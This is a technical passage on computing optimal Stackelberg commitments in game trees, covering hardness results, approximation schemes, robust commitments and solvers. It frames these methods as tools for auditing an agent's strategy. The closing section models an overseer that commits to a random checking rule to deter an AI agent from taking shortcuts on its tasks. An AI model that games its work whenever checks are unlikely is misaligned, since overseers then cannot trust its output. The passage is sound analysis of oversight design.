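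Convexity makes chance moves manageable. At a chance node, the computer averages the branches' polygons, weighting each by its branch's probability. The average has at most as many sides as the original polygons combined, so a polygon with five sides and one with seven give a polygon with at most twelve. When sets have gaps, the number of pieces can multiply, because every piece of one set can combine with every piece of the other. Bošanský and colleagues' algorithm for trees with signals and chance runs in time proportional to the number of decision points times the number of leaves.

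In Letchford's knapsack game, for example, signals let the leader randomize between recommending that the follower pay and recommending that it refuse when chance picks an item. She punishes the follower for refusing only if she recommended paying. This lets her put a fraction of an item in the knapsack. The best fractions are easy to find by taking items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, until the knapsack is full.

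In the earlier three-item example, the first two items fill the knapsack exactly, so the leader gets 7 with or without signals. If the weight limit is 4 instead of 5, the leader without signals must choose whole items, and her best choice is the third item alone, for a payoff of 5. With signals, she takes all of the first item (value 3, weight 2) and two thirds of the second (value 4, weight 3), for a payoff of $3+\tfrac83\approx5.67$.

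### Simultaneous moves and hidden information

Signals also remove the difficulty that simultaneous moves cause. Bošanský and colleagues compute the optimal commitment with one linear program, even in trees with chance moves. Let $\delta(s,a_1,a_2)$ be the probability that play reaches position $s$ and the leader then draws action $a_1$ for herself and $a_2$ for the follower. Let $v_2(s,a_1,a_2)$ be the follower's expected payoff from that point on, multiplied by this probability. For every recommendation $a_2$ and every alternative $a_2'$, the program requires

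$$\sum_{a_1}v_2(s,a_1,a_2)\ \ge\ \sum_{a_1}\delta(s,a_1,a_2)\,\mu(s,a_1,a_2').$$

Here $\mu(s,a_1,a_2')$ is the lowest payoff to which the leader can hold the follower after $a_1$ and $a_2'$. The left side is what the follower gets by obeying, and the right side is what it gets by switching to $a_2'$ and being punished. The follower doesn't see $a_1$ before it moves, but the recommendation gives it some information about $a_1$. The probabilities $\delta$ account for this by weighting each leader action by how often it accompanies that recommendation.

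Suppose the leader in the earlier two-by-two game recommends Right. The follower gets 1 from playing Right if the leader plays Down, and 1 from playing Left if the leader plays Up. The constraint therefore requires the leader to play Down at least as often as Up with this recommendation. The program's solution is to always recommend Right and play each row half the time, which gives the leader the same payoff as before, 3.5.

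The constraint is linear because the computer can work out every $\mu$ in advance. Signals make this possible by letting the leader use one strategy as the reward for one action and a separate strategy as the threat against another. Without signals, a single strategy has to serve both purposes, so the threats are unknowns too.

For two-player matrix games, Conitzer and Korzhyk use a single linear program instead of a separate one for each of the follower's actions. In tests on games with 50 actions per player, the single program was usually much faster, but it was slower on random zero-sum games and seemed to scale less well to larger games.

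*Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2016) gives a linear program for game trees with hidden information but no chance moves and uses it repeatedly to search for the best commitment without signals.

### Several followers and mediators

With more than one follower, signals can help even in a matrix game. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, the leader is a wildlife manager and the followers are a lion and a photographer. The manager goes to one of two open places, A or B. The lion goes to A or B or hides, and the photographer goes to A or B or stays home. The manager gets 2 for being where the lion is, 1 if the lion is in the open elsewhere, and 0 if it hides. The lion gets 0 if it meets a person and 1 otherwise. The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying home, and 0 for going out without finding it.

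The best correlated commitment is to toss a coin to choose between A and B, send the lion to the place not chosen, and tell the photographer to stay home. The lion is safe, the photographer would have only an even chance of finding it by going out, and the manager always gets 1.

Without signals, the lion comes into the open only if the manager always goes to the same place, say B. The lion can then go to A, but if it does so more than half the time, the photographer will go there too. The manager therefore gets at most 1/2, even if the followers play the equilibrium that is best for her.

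A single linear program solves such matrix games for any number of followers, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. But Jakub Černý's 2016 master's thesis, cited by Bošanský and colleagues, shows that the problem is NP-hard on game trees with two or more followers, even without chance moves.

*Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) considers a separate mediator that commits to a strategy for advising the players. The difficulty of finding the mediator's best strategy depends on what it may remember. If it can use everything the players have told it, a linear program finds the best strategy in polynomial time. For correlated equilibria, it may not use what it learned from one player when it advises another. This gives it imperfect recall and makes the problem NP-hard.

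They also convert the mediator's problem into a zero-sum game. Chance secretly decides whether an adversary takes control of one of the players, and the adversary looks for a profitable way to disobey. The mediator's expected payoff in this game is

$$u_0-\lambda\sum_i g_i,$$

where $u_0$ is its original payoff when everyone obeys, $g_i$ is what player $i$ gains from the adversary's chosen deviation, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the mediator's strategy is an optimal commitment exactly when its exploitability in this game is zero. An auditor can therefore test a mediator with methods built for zero-sum games, although the penalty makes the payoffs range widely, which caused problems for deep reinforcement learning.

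The timing of the advice also affects the difficulty when nobody can commit. In a correlated equilibrium, every player must be willing to follow the advice, including the one who would be the leader if commitment were possible. In *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025) ask whether some equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a given threshold. The table covers trees with chance moves and any number of players.

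| Advice to the players | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A complete plan at the start | PSPACE-hard |
| One recommendation at each decision | NP-complete |
| None (Nash equilibrium) | ∃ℝ-complete |

In matrix games, the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium. In game trees, if players receive advice at the start, finding the best correlated equilibrium is at least as hard as finding the best Nash equilibrium, and strictly harder unless ∃ℝ equals PSPACE. The class ∃ℝ, which lies between NP and PSPACE, contains the problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The proof uses a small game in which every optimal correlated equilibrium of this kind must randomise over exponentially many combinations of plans. An earlier version of the paper by Cheval and colleagues extended the PSPACE result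 to games without chance moves, but they withdrew that claim after finding that one of their constructions did not support it.

These results do not transfer directly to commitment, because a committed leader's plan can include actions she would later prefer not to take. This freedom can only help her, so in a matrix game with one follower, she gets at least as much as in any correlated equilibrium.

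### Shared positions and memory

Letchford's hardness proof for shared positions depends on the leader having no memory of how play reached a position. The table shows how memory and signals change the difficulty in two-player games where both players see every move.

| What the leader can use | Without chance moves | With chance moves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither memory nor signals | NP-hard | NP-hard |
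| Memory | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Signals | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Memory and signals | Polynomial | Polynomial |

Bošanský and colleagues originally listed the case with signals but no memory as NP-hard. A 2016 revision of their paper withdraws the proof in a footnote, although its discussion section still cites the result. Later work on shared positions lets the leader's behaviour depend on the history of play, so it does not settle the case without memory.

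*Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček, 2021) shows that memory can take the place of signals. In a simplified version of its example, the follower first chooses whether to continue or to end the game safely, with 0 for the leader and 5 for the follower. If the follower continues, the leader takes one of two routes to the same position, where the follower chooses Up or Down. After Up, the leader can give herself 3 and the follower 4. After Down, she can give herself 1 and the follower 6. In either case, she can instead give both players 0.

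Without memory, the leader can get at most 1, because the follower requires 5 and can get it only by going Down. With memory, she tosses a coin to choose between two routes, and the follower treats the first as a recommendation to go Up and the second as a recommendation to go Down. If the follower obeys, she allows the good outcome. Otherwise, she gives both players 0. On average, the follower gets 5 and the leader gets 2.

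If an auditor recorded this agent's behaviour by position alone, the agent would seem to punish the follower at random half the time after either Up or Down. Up would then appear to be worth 2 to the follower and Down 3, so the auditor would expect the follower to take the safe outcome and would calculate the agent's payoff as 0 instead of 2.

Aradhye and colleagues prove that the leader needs a number of memory states proportional only to the number of positions, even though there may be exponentially many histories. These include a "red flag" state that records disobedience and triggers punishment for the rest of the game. The optimal commitment then takes polynomial time to compute. This remains true if play can return to earlier positions, provided no payoff is negative, because under some optimal commitment, play never visits any position more than twice.

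Memory alone does not remove the difficulty that chance moves create. In the knapsack game, chance picks the item and the follower then immediately decides whether to pay. The leader has no move in between that could serve as a signal, so the problem remains NP-hard.

*Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) gives the leader both memory and signals. Its algorithm takes polynomial time in games with chance moves and shared positions, as long as the players take turns and the game has a fixed maximum length. A game with shared positions can be much smaller to write down than the equivalent tree. For example, in a version of Nim where two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of 50, there are only about 100 positions, counting whose turn it is, but about 20 billion ways to play the game to the end.

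In such games, even a convex set of payoff pairs can have exponentially many corners, so the algorithm doesn't store them all. For each of the follower's actions, it needs only the point where the follower is just willing to continue rather than deviate and be punished. It finds this point with a binary search over weightings of the two players' payoffs, then saves the result for reuse.

The fixed length matters because, according to Bošanský and colleagues, *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) showed that correlated commitment is NP-hard in infinite games with discounted payoffs.

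### An upper bound for the commitment audit

Every ordinary commitment is also a commitment with signals, in which the leader always recommends what the follower would have done anyway. It follows that

$$\text{agent's payoff}\ \le\ \text{best without signals}\ \le\ \text{best with signals}.$$

In a two-player tree where the players see every move, the auditor can compute the upper bound in polynomial time, even with chance moves. If the agent's payoff equals the bound, its strategy is an optimal commitment. Otherwise, its payoff is below the optimum by at most the difference, and may still be optimal.

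In the knapsack game with a limit of 5, an agent that earns 7 passes because the bound is also 7. With a limit of 4, an agent that earns 5 falls short of the bound of 5.67. But the best payoff without signals in this game is always a whole number, so an auditor who knows this can round the bound down to 5 and prove that the agent is optimal.

Rounding does not always help. Suppose the knapsack game has one item, with value 100 and weight 5, and the limit is 4. The item doesn't fit, so the leader can't earn more than 0 with an ordinary commitment. With signals, the leader recommends paying 80% of the time, the follower expects to lose exactly 4, and the leader gets 80. An agent that earns 0 is optimal without signals, but the test still leaves a gap of 80. This gap grows without limit as the item's value increases.

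If the agent can communicate with the follower, the bound is the right benchmark, and an agent that earns 0 could earn 80 more. It doesn't need a separate message channel. If the agent has a visible but otherwise harmless choice after the follower enters and before the follower decides whether to pay, it can use that choice as the recommendation, and an ordinary commitment earns the full 80. An auditor should therefore check whether the agent has such moves before attributing the gap to the lack of signals.

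## Approximating the optimal commitment and solving larger games

The version with signals gives a bound that can be far above the payoff an agent can get without them. For trees with chance moves where both players see every move, Bošanský and colleagues give a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), which gets as close to the optimum as the auditor wants. Outside this class, even a rough approximation can be NP-hard to compute, so auditors rely on solvers that are often fast but may take exponential time.

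### A table of trade-offs for each position

The algorithm chooses a small payoff step and works up from the leaves, building a table at each position. The entry $A[k]$ is the most that the leader can offer the follower from that position on while getting at least $k$ herself, where $k$ is a multiple of the step. If she cannot get $k$, the entry is $-\infty$. These are the rules for a leaf and for nodes with two branches, L and R:

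- **Leaf.** If the payoffs are $u_1$ and $u_2$, then $A[k]=u_2$ when $k\le u_1$, and $-\infty$ otherwise.
- **Leader node.** The leader can enter L with any probability $p$, so the computer looks for the best combination of an entry from each branch:

$$A[k]=\max_{i,j,p}\big\{\,p\,A_L[i]+(1-p)\,A_R[j]\ :\ p\,i+(1-p)\,j\ge k\,\big\}.$$

- **Chance node.** The formula is the same, but the game fixes $p$.
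- **Follower node.** As in the exact algorithm for trees without chance, an entry from one branch survives only if it offers the follower at least the punishment value of the other. $A[k]$ is the larger of the surviving entries.

A node with more than two branches becomes several nodes with two branches each. At the root, the largest $k$ with a finite entry is the payoff the leader can secure, and the choices that produced this entry make up her strategy.

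The table stays small even after chance moves because, for each payoff step, it stores only the pair that gives the follower the most. The other pairs can be dropped because a higher payoff for the follower never makes it harder to keep the follower on the intended path.

In the three-item knapsack game (values 3, 4 and 5, weights 2, 3 and 4), this is the table at the chance node that picks the item:

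| Leader gets at least | Most she can offer the follower | Items at which she punishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 to 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 3 |
| 6 or 7 | −5 | 1 and 2 |
| 8 | −6 | 1 and 3 |
| 9 | −7 | 2 and 3 |
| 10 to 12 | −9 | All three |

The follower loses 5 by staying out, so the algorithm discards the last three rows, and the leader gets 7. The table has an entry for each possible leader payoff, rather than each possible weight as in the standard knapsack table, so it would have 13 entries however many digits the weights had. If the values have 50 digits, the algorithm rounds them.

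### Why the algorithm rounds only the leader's payoff

Errors in the leader's payoff add up across the levels of the tree. When the computer averages two entries at a leader or chance node, the result usually falls between two steps, and the computer rounds it down. This rounding lowers her payoff by at most one step per level, or $H$ steps in a tree of height $H$. With a step of $\varepsilon/H$, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon$.

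Errors in the follower's payoff can do much more damage, because they can change what the follower does. Suppose the follower loses 4.99 instead of 5 by staying out of the three-item game. A program that rounded this to 5 would still have the leader punish at items 1 and 2. The follower would then lose 5 by entering but only 4.99 by staying out, so it would stay out and the leader would get nothing. She could have earned 5 by punishing only at item 3, so an error of 0.01 in the follower's payoff would reduce hers by 5. The algorithm avoids this by storing the follower's payoffs exactly.

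### The cost and meaning of an approximate audit

Let $U$ be the range of the leader's payoffs and $T$ the number of nodes in the tree. Each table has $UH/\varepsilon$ entries, and to fill in one entry at a leader node, the computer tries every pair of entries from the two branches. The running time is therefore proportional to

$$\left(\frac{UH}{\varepsilon}\right)^{3}T.$$

If the leader can commit only to a pure strategy, she just picks the better branch at each of her nodes. Chance nodes then take the most time, and a shortcut reduces the cube to a square. For a tree with a million nodes, a height of 20 and a payoff range of 1, the bounds are as follows, ignoring constant factors:

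| Error allowed | Entries per table | Steps, behavioural commitment | Steps, pure commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 8 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^10 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 8 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^12 |

At a billion steps per second, the behavioural calculation takes a little over two hours for an error of 0.1 and about three months for an error of 0.01. The pure calculation takes 40 seconds for an error of 0.1 and 67 minutes for an error of 0.01. A best-response search of the same tree takes about a million steps, or about a millisecond.

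Suppose the agent earns $a$ when it announces its strategy, and the algorithm returns a strategy that earns $w$. The optimum lies between $w$ and $w+\varepsilon$, so the agent's shortfall is at least $w-a$ and at most $w-a+\varepsilon$. If $a$ is at least $w$, the auditor can certify that the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. If $a$ is below $w$, the returned strategy is one that would have earned the agent more. In the three-item game, for example, the agent that passed every local check earned 5, and for any $\varepsilon$ below 2 the algorithm returns a strategy that earns more than 5.

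Deciding whether the agent is exactly optimal is still coNP-hard. In the game used to prove this, the auditor must distinguish a payoff of $K$ from one of $K-\tfrac12$, which requires an error below one half. If payoffs run up to 10^50, the tables would need more than 10^50 entries. But if the auditor accepts an error of 1% of the payoff range, the number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on how many digits the payoffs have, although each operation takes longer on longer numbers.

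### Games that are hard to approximate

The FPTAS requires knowing the follower's exact payoffs. Letchford studies matrix games in which the follower has one of $\tau$ types, each with its own payoffs, and the leader knows only how likely each type is. She can find the best commitment against each type, test each commitment against the whole distribution of types, and keep the best. If payoffs are never negative, this earns at least $1/\tau$ of the optimum. Letchford proves that unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee $1/\tau^{1-c}$ of the optimum for any constant $c>0$, even if the follower has only two actions.

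The proof starts from a graph with *n* vertices and creates one leader action and one follower type for each vertex. The leader earns 1 if the follower plays A and 0 if it plays B. A follower of type *v* gets *n* from A if the leader plays *v*'s action, and 0 otherwise. B gives it 1, plus *n*² if the leader plays the action of a neighbouring vertex. To make type *v* choose A, the leader must play *v*'s action with probability at least 1/*n*, but then every neighbouring type prefers B. The types that choose A therefore form a set of vertices with no edges between them, and large sets like this are known to be hard to find, even approximately.

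If the leader maximizes her worst payoff across follower types instead of her average payoff, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the optimum unless P equals NP. Letchford shows that it is NP-hard even to tell whether she can secure a payoff of 1 against every type or will get 0 against at least one.

Adding a second follower also makes the optimal commitment hard to approximate. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) notes that Conitzer and Sandholm's NP-hardness proof for three-player matrix games also rules out close approximation, and extends the result to repeated three-player games.

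For two-player trees with hidden information, Letchford's 3SAT construction rules out any guaranteed error below one half. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021) describes the tree games with known polynomial-time algorithms, exact or approximate, as highly restricted, giving as examples games where both players see everything and games where the follower is a machine with limited memory. The paper adds one class of games with hidden information to those with known algorithms.

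Bošanský and colleagues conjecture that no approximation scheme exists for trees with simultaneous moves, but they do not prove it. Their NP-hardness proof does not rule one out, because it reduces from knapsack, which has an FPTAS. No later work appears to have settled the question.

*Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (Caragiannis, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder a problem can become when randomising is banned. In its game, two taxi firms each send *n* driverless cars to the same *n* riders. The first firm announces which car will go to which rider, and the second responds. Each rider takes the closer car, or the first firm's if the distances are equal. The game is zero-sum, and a single linear program finds the first firm's best randomised plan. But a firm cannot easily position its cars in advance if it chooses at random among a huge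 number of plans, so Caragiannis and colleagues look for the best deterministic plan.

They prove that deciding whether the first firm can keep even one rider is NP-complete, which rules out any guarantee of a fixed fraction of the optimum. Getting within about *n*/24 riders of the optimum, or about 41 for 1,000 riders, is also NP-hard. Their algorithm splits the best randomised plan into deterministic ones and picks the best, which is guaranteed to be within *n*/2 riders of the optimum. The guarantee is tighter when the first firm is in a strong position. If the best plan keeps 980 of 1,000 riders, the algorithm keeps at least 800. On real trip data, it performed much better than its guarantee. If all the cars and riders are on a straight line, the optimum can be computed in about *n*³ steps.

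### Followers who look only a few moves ahead

Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead and score the positions they reach. In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2020) study how a leader should commit to a strategy against such a follower. At each decision, the follower chooses the action with the highest expected score at its search depth, given the leader's strategy. It may change its plan later, as its search reaches deeper into the game.

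A less capable follower might seem easier to plan against, but in most cases it isn't.

| What the follower sees | Moves it looks ahead | How it breaks ties | Finding the best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | Against the leader, or by a fixed rule | Polynomial |
| Everything | 1 | For the leader | NP-hard to get more than 7/8 of the optimum |
| Everything | 2 or more | Any way | NP-hard |
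| Only part of the state | 1 or more | Any way | NP-hard |

A follower that sees everything and looks one move ahead compares scores that the leader's strategy does not affect. The auditor can therefore list the follower's top-scoring actions at each node in advance. If the follower breaks ties against the leader, choosing among these actions is a zero-sum game that one linear program can solve.

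If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the two players act as a team whose members have different information. Kroer and Sandholm's proof uses much the same 3SAT game as the earlier proof for a forgetful player. Chance draws a clause, the follower picks one of its three variables, and the leader sets that variable without seeing the clause. All three variables have the same score, so the tie-breaking rule decides which one the follower picks. The leader's best payoff is again the largest fraction of clauses that an assignment can satisfy, so the same limit of 7/8 applies. The hardness here comes from the favourable tie-breaking rule, which made no difference to the earlier hardness results.

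For the hard cases, Kroer and Sandholm give integer programs, which are linear programs with some variables restricted to whole numbers. In their experiments on two recreational games, the follower often still got the value of the game if its scores matched the expected payoffs in some equilibrium, but they prove that accurate scores don't guarantee this. All these methods require the follower's scoring function, and a leader who gets it wrong may choose a strategy that the follower can exploit.

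### Followers who are almost rational

The FPTAS assumes that the follower best responds exactly and breaks ties in the leader's favour, but a trained follower may do neither. In the three-item knapsack game, the leader earns 7 only if the follower pays when indifferent between paying and refusing, and she earns nothing if it refuses. She can't make paying strictly better, because refusing never gives the follower a lower payoff than paying.

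In other games, the leader can protect herself with little loss of payoff. In the earlier two-by-two game, she wants the follower to play Right, and her optimal commitment is to play Up half the time. Playing Up less often makes Left worse for the follower.

| Probability of Up | What the follower loses by playing Left | Leader's payoff if it plays Right | Leader's payoff if it plays Left |
|---|---|---|---|
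| 50% | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 3.49 | 1.49 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 3.45 | 1.45 |
| 0% | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, analyse this trade-off for matrix games. They assume that the follower considers every action whose payoff is less than $\delta$ below that of its best response, and picks the one that is worst for the leader. In the two-by-two game, for $\delta$ up to 1, the leader's best robust commitment is to play Up with probability $(1-\delta)/2$, which earns her $3.5-\delta/2$. For larger $\delta$, she can't rule out Left, and her payoff drops from 3 to 2, the guaranteed payoff of Up.

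The point at which this happens depends on what Gan and colleagues call the inducibility gap, $\Delta$. It is the largest margin by which the leader can make each of the follower's actions its best one, given a suitable commitment for each. In this game, it is 1. With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that for $\delta<\Delta$,

$$\text{best robust payoff}\ \ge\ \text{best ordinary payoff}-\frac{\delta}{\Delta}.$$

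The proof mixes the optimal commitment with a second strategy that makes the follower's intended action better than the rest by $\Delta$. Giving the second strategy a weight of $\delta/\Delta$ ensures that any other action lowers the follower's payoff by at least $\delta$. Linear programs can find this mixture, so a leader can protect herself against small errors in polynomial time.

Finding the best robust commitment is much harder. Gan and colleagues prove that for any fixed $\delta$ it is NP-hard to get within $1/(2n)$ of the optimum, where *n* is the number of follower actions. This rules out an FPTAS. Their approximation scheme takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The ordinary optimal commitment and the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff are not reliable substitutes. In one example, both fall short of the best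 robust commitment by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

The kind of error also matters. Gan and colleagues' follower picks one action, but a neural network usually gives some probability to every action. Suppose the leader in the two-by-two game plays Up 45% of the time, so that playing Left costs the follower 0.1. A follower that plays Left half the time loses only 0.05 on average, but it reduces the leader's payoff from 3.45 to 2.45. If the follower may lose up to $\delta$ on average, it can play Left with probability $\delta/(1-2p)$, where $p$ is the probability of Up. Each time it does so, the leader loses 2, so she can count on

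$$3+p-\frac{2\delta}{1-2p}.$$

For small $\delta$, the leader's guaranteed payoff is highest at $p=\tfrac12-\sqrt\delta$, where it equals $3.5-2\sqrt\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, she should play Up 40% of the time, which guarantees her 3.3. If she had assumed that the follower picks a single action instead of randomizing, she would have expected 3.495.

Checking how a fixed strategy performs under such errors is much easier than finding the best robust one. Once the agent's strategy is fixed, both players' expected payoffs are linear in the follower's sequence-form strategy, so the auditor can use one linear program to find the lowest payoff the agent could get from any follower whose average loss is at most $\delta$. This works in game trees with chance moves and hidden information, as long as the follower has perfect recall. Setting $\delta$ to zero shows how much the agent depends on favourable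 tie-breaking. In the knapsack game, the agent that earns 7 in theory would score 0 on this test.

An agent that depends on a favourable tie can often remove that dependence by changing its strategy slightly, as the leader does when she plays Up 49% of the time. Sinha shows that this can fail when the players are averse to risk. In one example, the leader is best off if the follower randomises evenly between two actions. The follower is willing to do this at only one commitment, and strictly prefers one of the actions at any other. Even the smallest change to the commitment therefore cuts the leader's risk-adjusted payoff from 1/2 to 1/4.

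*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) computes robust commitments directly in game trees for leaders who are uncertain about the follower's payoffs, or about the scoring function of a follower with limited lookahead. The method is again an integer program, so its running time has no polynomial bound.

### Solvers for larger games

The main exact solvers for trees with hidden information are also based on integer programming. Each leaf's contribution to the leader's expected payoff depends on the product of the leader's and follower's probabilities of playing towards that leaf, and a linear program cannot multiply two unknowns. But the follower always has a best response that doesn't randomise, so a yes-or-no variable can represent its part of the product. Kroer and Sandholm's program shifts the payoffs so that none is negative, then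 replaces the product with two linear constraints. One limits a leaf's contribution to what the leader's probabilities allow, and the other sets it to zero if the follower's variable is "no".

*Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, which Bošanský and Čermák published in 2015, uses the sequence form to avoid listing every pure strategy. Its algorithm still needs a yes-or-no variable for each sequence of follower actions, and the solver may have to try exponentially many combinations.

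*Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* starts from the easier problem with signals instead:

1. Solve a linear program for the best commitment with signals. Its value is an upper bound on the best payoff without them.
2. If the leader never recommends two different actions at the same follower information set, she doesn't need signals. The solution is then a candidate for the best ordinary commitment.
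3. Otherwise, choose an information set with conflicting recommendations and create a separate version of the problem for each action there, in which the leader may recommend only that action.
4. Continue with the version that has the highest upper bound, and stop when no remaining bound exceeds the best candidate's payoff.

In games with chance moves, a modified program still gives a valid upper bound. Two variants of the method add binary variables where recommendations conflict. One adds them at one information set at a time, and the other adds them at all the conflicting sets together.

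The researchers compared these methods with the 2015 program on 844 randomly generated games. In each game, the follower had between 300,000 and 3 million complete plans. A follower making thirteen independent three-way choices would have about 1.6 million plans.

| Method | Solved within 1 second | Solved within 30 seconds | Slowest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 integer program | 2 | 151 | 2.5 hours |
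| Signals, separate versions | 583 | 828 | 773 seconds |
| Signals, variables at one set at a time | 483 | 834 | 146 seconds |
| Signals, variables at all conflicting sets | 529 | 839 | 57 seconds |

The first new variant solved the most games within a second. It also had the slowest outliers, because it has to solve many linear programs when recommendations conflict in many places.

The improvement was smaller in a search game, where two patrol units try to catch an intruder crossing a network. The intruder leaves tracks and can spend a turn erasing them. With four moves, the 2015 program took 25 seconds and the new variants took 5 to 9 seconds. With six moves, the 2015 program took almost 12 hours and the new variants took 3 to 3.3 hours. The two extra moves made even the fastest method more than a thousand times slower. Best-response audits scale much further. Rudolph and colleagues' software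 handles games with millions of information sets in under a minute.

An auditor already has a strategy to test, and can save time by starting the search with the agent's payoff as the best value found so far. If every remaining upper bound is at or below that payoff, the agent's strategy is optimal and the search can stop. If time runs out first, the agent's shortfall is at most the difference between the highest remaining bound and its payoff.

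Solvers can also handle larger games by not considering every strategy. *Incremental Strategy Generation for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Černý, Bošanský and Kiekintveld, 2018) adapts a technique that had produced large speedups in one-shot security games, which starts with a restricted set of strategies and adds more as needed. *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) calls this approach the state of the art at the time, but notes that every existing solver computed the whole commitment before play began. It proposes solving a smaller commitment problem during play instead.

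*Double-oracle sampling method for Stackelberg Equilibrium approximation in general-sum extensive-form games* (2019) samples follower strategies and, for each one, looks for a leader strategy that makes it a best response, without using linear programs. A commitment that earns more than the agent's proves that the agent falls short of the optimum, but sampling gives no upper bound on the shortfall.

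*Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (Ling, Kolter and Fang, 2022) replaces exact tables of trade-offs with a neural network for games too large to search. The network takes a description of a position and predicts the leader's best payoff for each payoff the follower might receive. Training samples positions, uses the network's predictions for the next positions to calculate a target for each one, and adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to those targets. Chess programs learn to evaluate positions in a similar way, but they need only one number per position.

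Ling and colleagues use a small game to show why one number isn't enough to describe the value of a position. The follower can leave and get *k*, or stay. If it stays, the leader chooses between two outcomes: one gives her 10 and the follower −1, and the other gives her −1 and the follower 1. She has to offer the follower at least *k* to make it stay, so for *k* between −1 and 1 her best payoff is $(9-11k)/2$. The value of the position after the follower stays therefore depends on what the follower could have got by leaving, and only the full trade-off between the two players' payoffs covers every case.

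As in the FPTAS, errors about the follower are dangerous. If the network slightly overestimates how much the leader can give the follower, she may promise a payoff she cannot deliver, and the follower will ignore her recommendation. Ling and colleagues designed their method so that the follower never gains by ignoring a recommendation, even when the network is inaccurate.

The method finds commitments with signals in games without hidden information, so it does not apply to poker. Its result would be an upper bound for an agent that sends no signals if the trade-offs were exact, but when a network learns them, the guarantee depends on the network's error across all positions. In a game too large to search, an auditor can measure that error only on a sample of positions, so the network's estimate of the optimum may be too low.

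## Overseers who commit to a checking rule

In the commitment problems so far, the agent led by announcing a strategy. An overseer can lead instead by announcing how it will check the agent's work. The agent then becomes the follower, and the overseer looks for the checking rule that makes good behaviour the agent's best response.

### Checking one task

Suppose an agent can do a task properly, for a payoff of 0, or take a shortcut. The shortcut gains it 1 if nobody notices and costs it 4 if the overseer catches it. If the overseer checks with probability $p$, the shortcut is worth

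$$(1-p)-4p = 1-5p.$$

Checking with probability 0.2 therefore removes the incentive but leaves the agent indifferent, so a cautious overseer checks slightly more often. In general, for a gain of $g$ and a penalty of $c$, the probability must be at least $g/(g+c)$.

This calculation assumes that every check finds the shortcut. If checks find it only half the time, the overseer has to check with probability 0.4. If they find it less than one time in five, even checking every task won't deter the agent.

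Suppose an overseer loses 1 for each check and 10 for each shortcut it misses, while a shortcut it catches does no damage. An overseer who cannot commit will want to stop checking once the agent behaves, and the agent will then go back to taking shortcuts. In the equilibrium without commitment, the overseer checks 20% of tasks and the agent takes the shortcut 10% of the time, just often enough to make checking worthwhile. The overseer then loses an average of 1 per task, compared with 0.2 if it commits to checking the same 20%.

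Commitment also changes what a harsher penalty achieves. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, a committed overseer can halve its checks. Without commitment, the overseer also halves its checks, but the agent takes as many shortcuts as before, because the overseer's costs determine that number. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between a problem-solving AI system and an auditor that inspects its work.

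### Sharing checks among several tasks

With the original payoffs, one check can protect a batch of five tasks if the overseer picks one of the five at random. In a batch of ten, picking evenly gives each task only a 0.1 probability of being checked, and every shortcut gains the agent 0.5 on average. If checks deter shortcuts but don't repair the damage, the overseer does better to protect the five most important tasks and leave the others unchecked. When tasks need different checking probabilities, choosing which to protect is a knapsack problem, like the one that makes commitment hard in game trees.

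If the agent can take only one shortcut per batch, the overseer can steer it towards a less harmful one. Suppose a shortcut does serious damage on nine tasks and little on the tenth. The overseer checks each of the nine with probability 1/9 and never checks the tenth. The agent then chooses the tenth, because a shortcut there gains it 1, compared with 4/9 on any other task.

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, study a model of this second kind in which the overseer also chooses the punishment. One of their examples is a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The auditor can inspect one of *n* targets, and the employee commits a violation at one of them. The auditor announces a probability $p_i$ of inspecting each target and a punishment $x$ between 0 and 1. Harsh punishment has a cost, such as a fearful workplace, so the auditor pays $ax$ whether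 or not it catches anyone. If the employee picks target $t$, the payoffs are

$$\text{auditor: } p_tD_t^a+(1-p_t)D_t^u-ax,\qquad \text{employee: } p_t(E_t^a-x)+(1-p_t)E_t^u,$$

where $D$ and $E$ are the auditor's and the employee's payoffs before punishment, with superscript $a$ for an audited target and $u$ for an unaudited one.

As in matrix games, the auditor solves a separate problem for each target it might steer the employee towards. But the employee's payoff contains $p_tx$, a product of two unknowns, so these problems are not linear programs. Their constraints are also nonconvex, so standard convex optimization methods don't apply.

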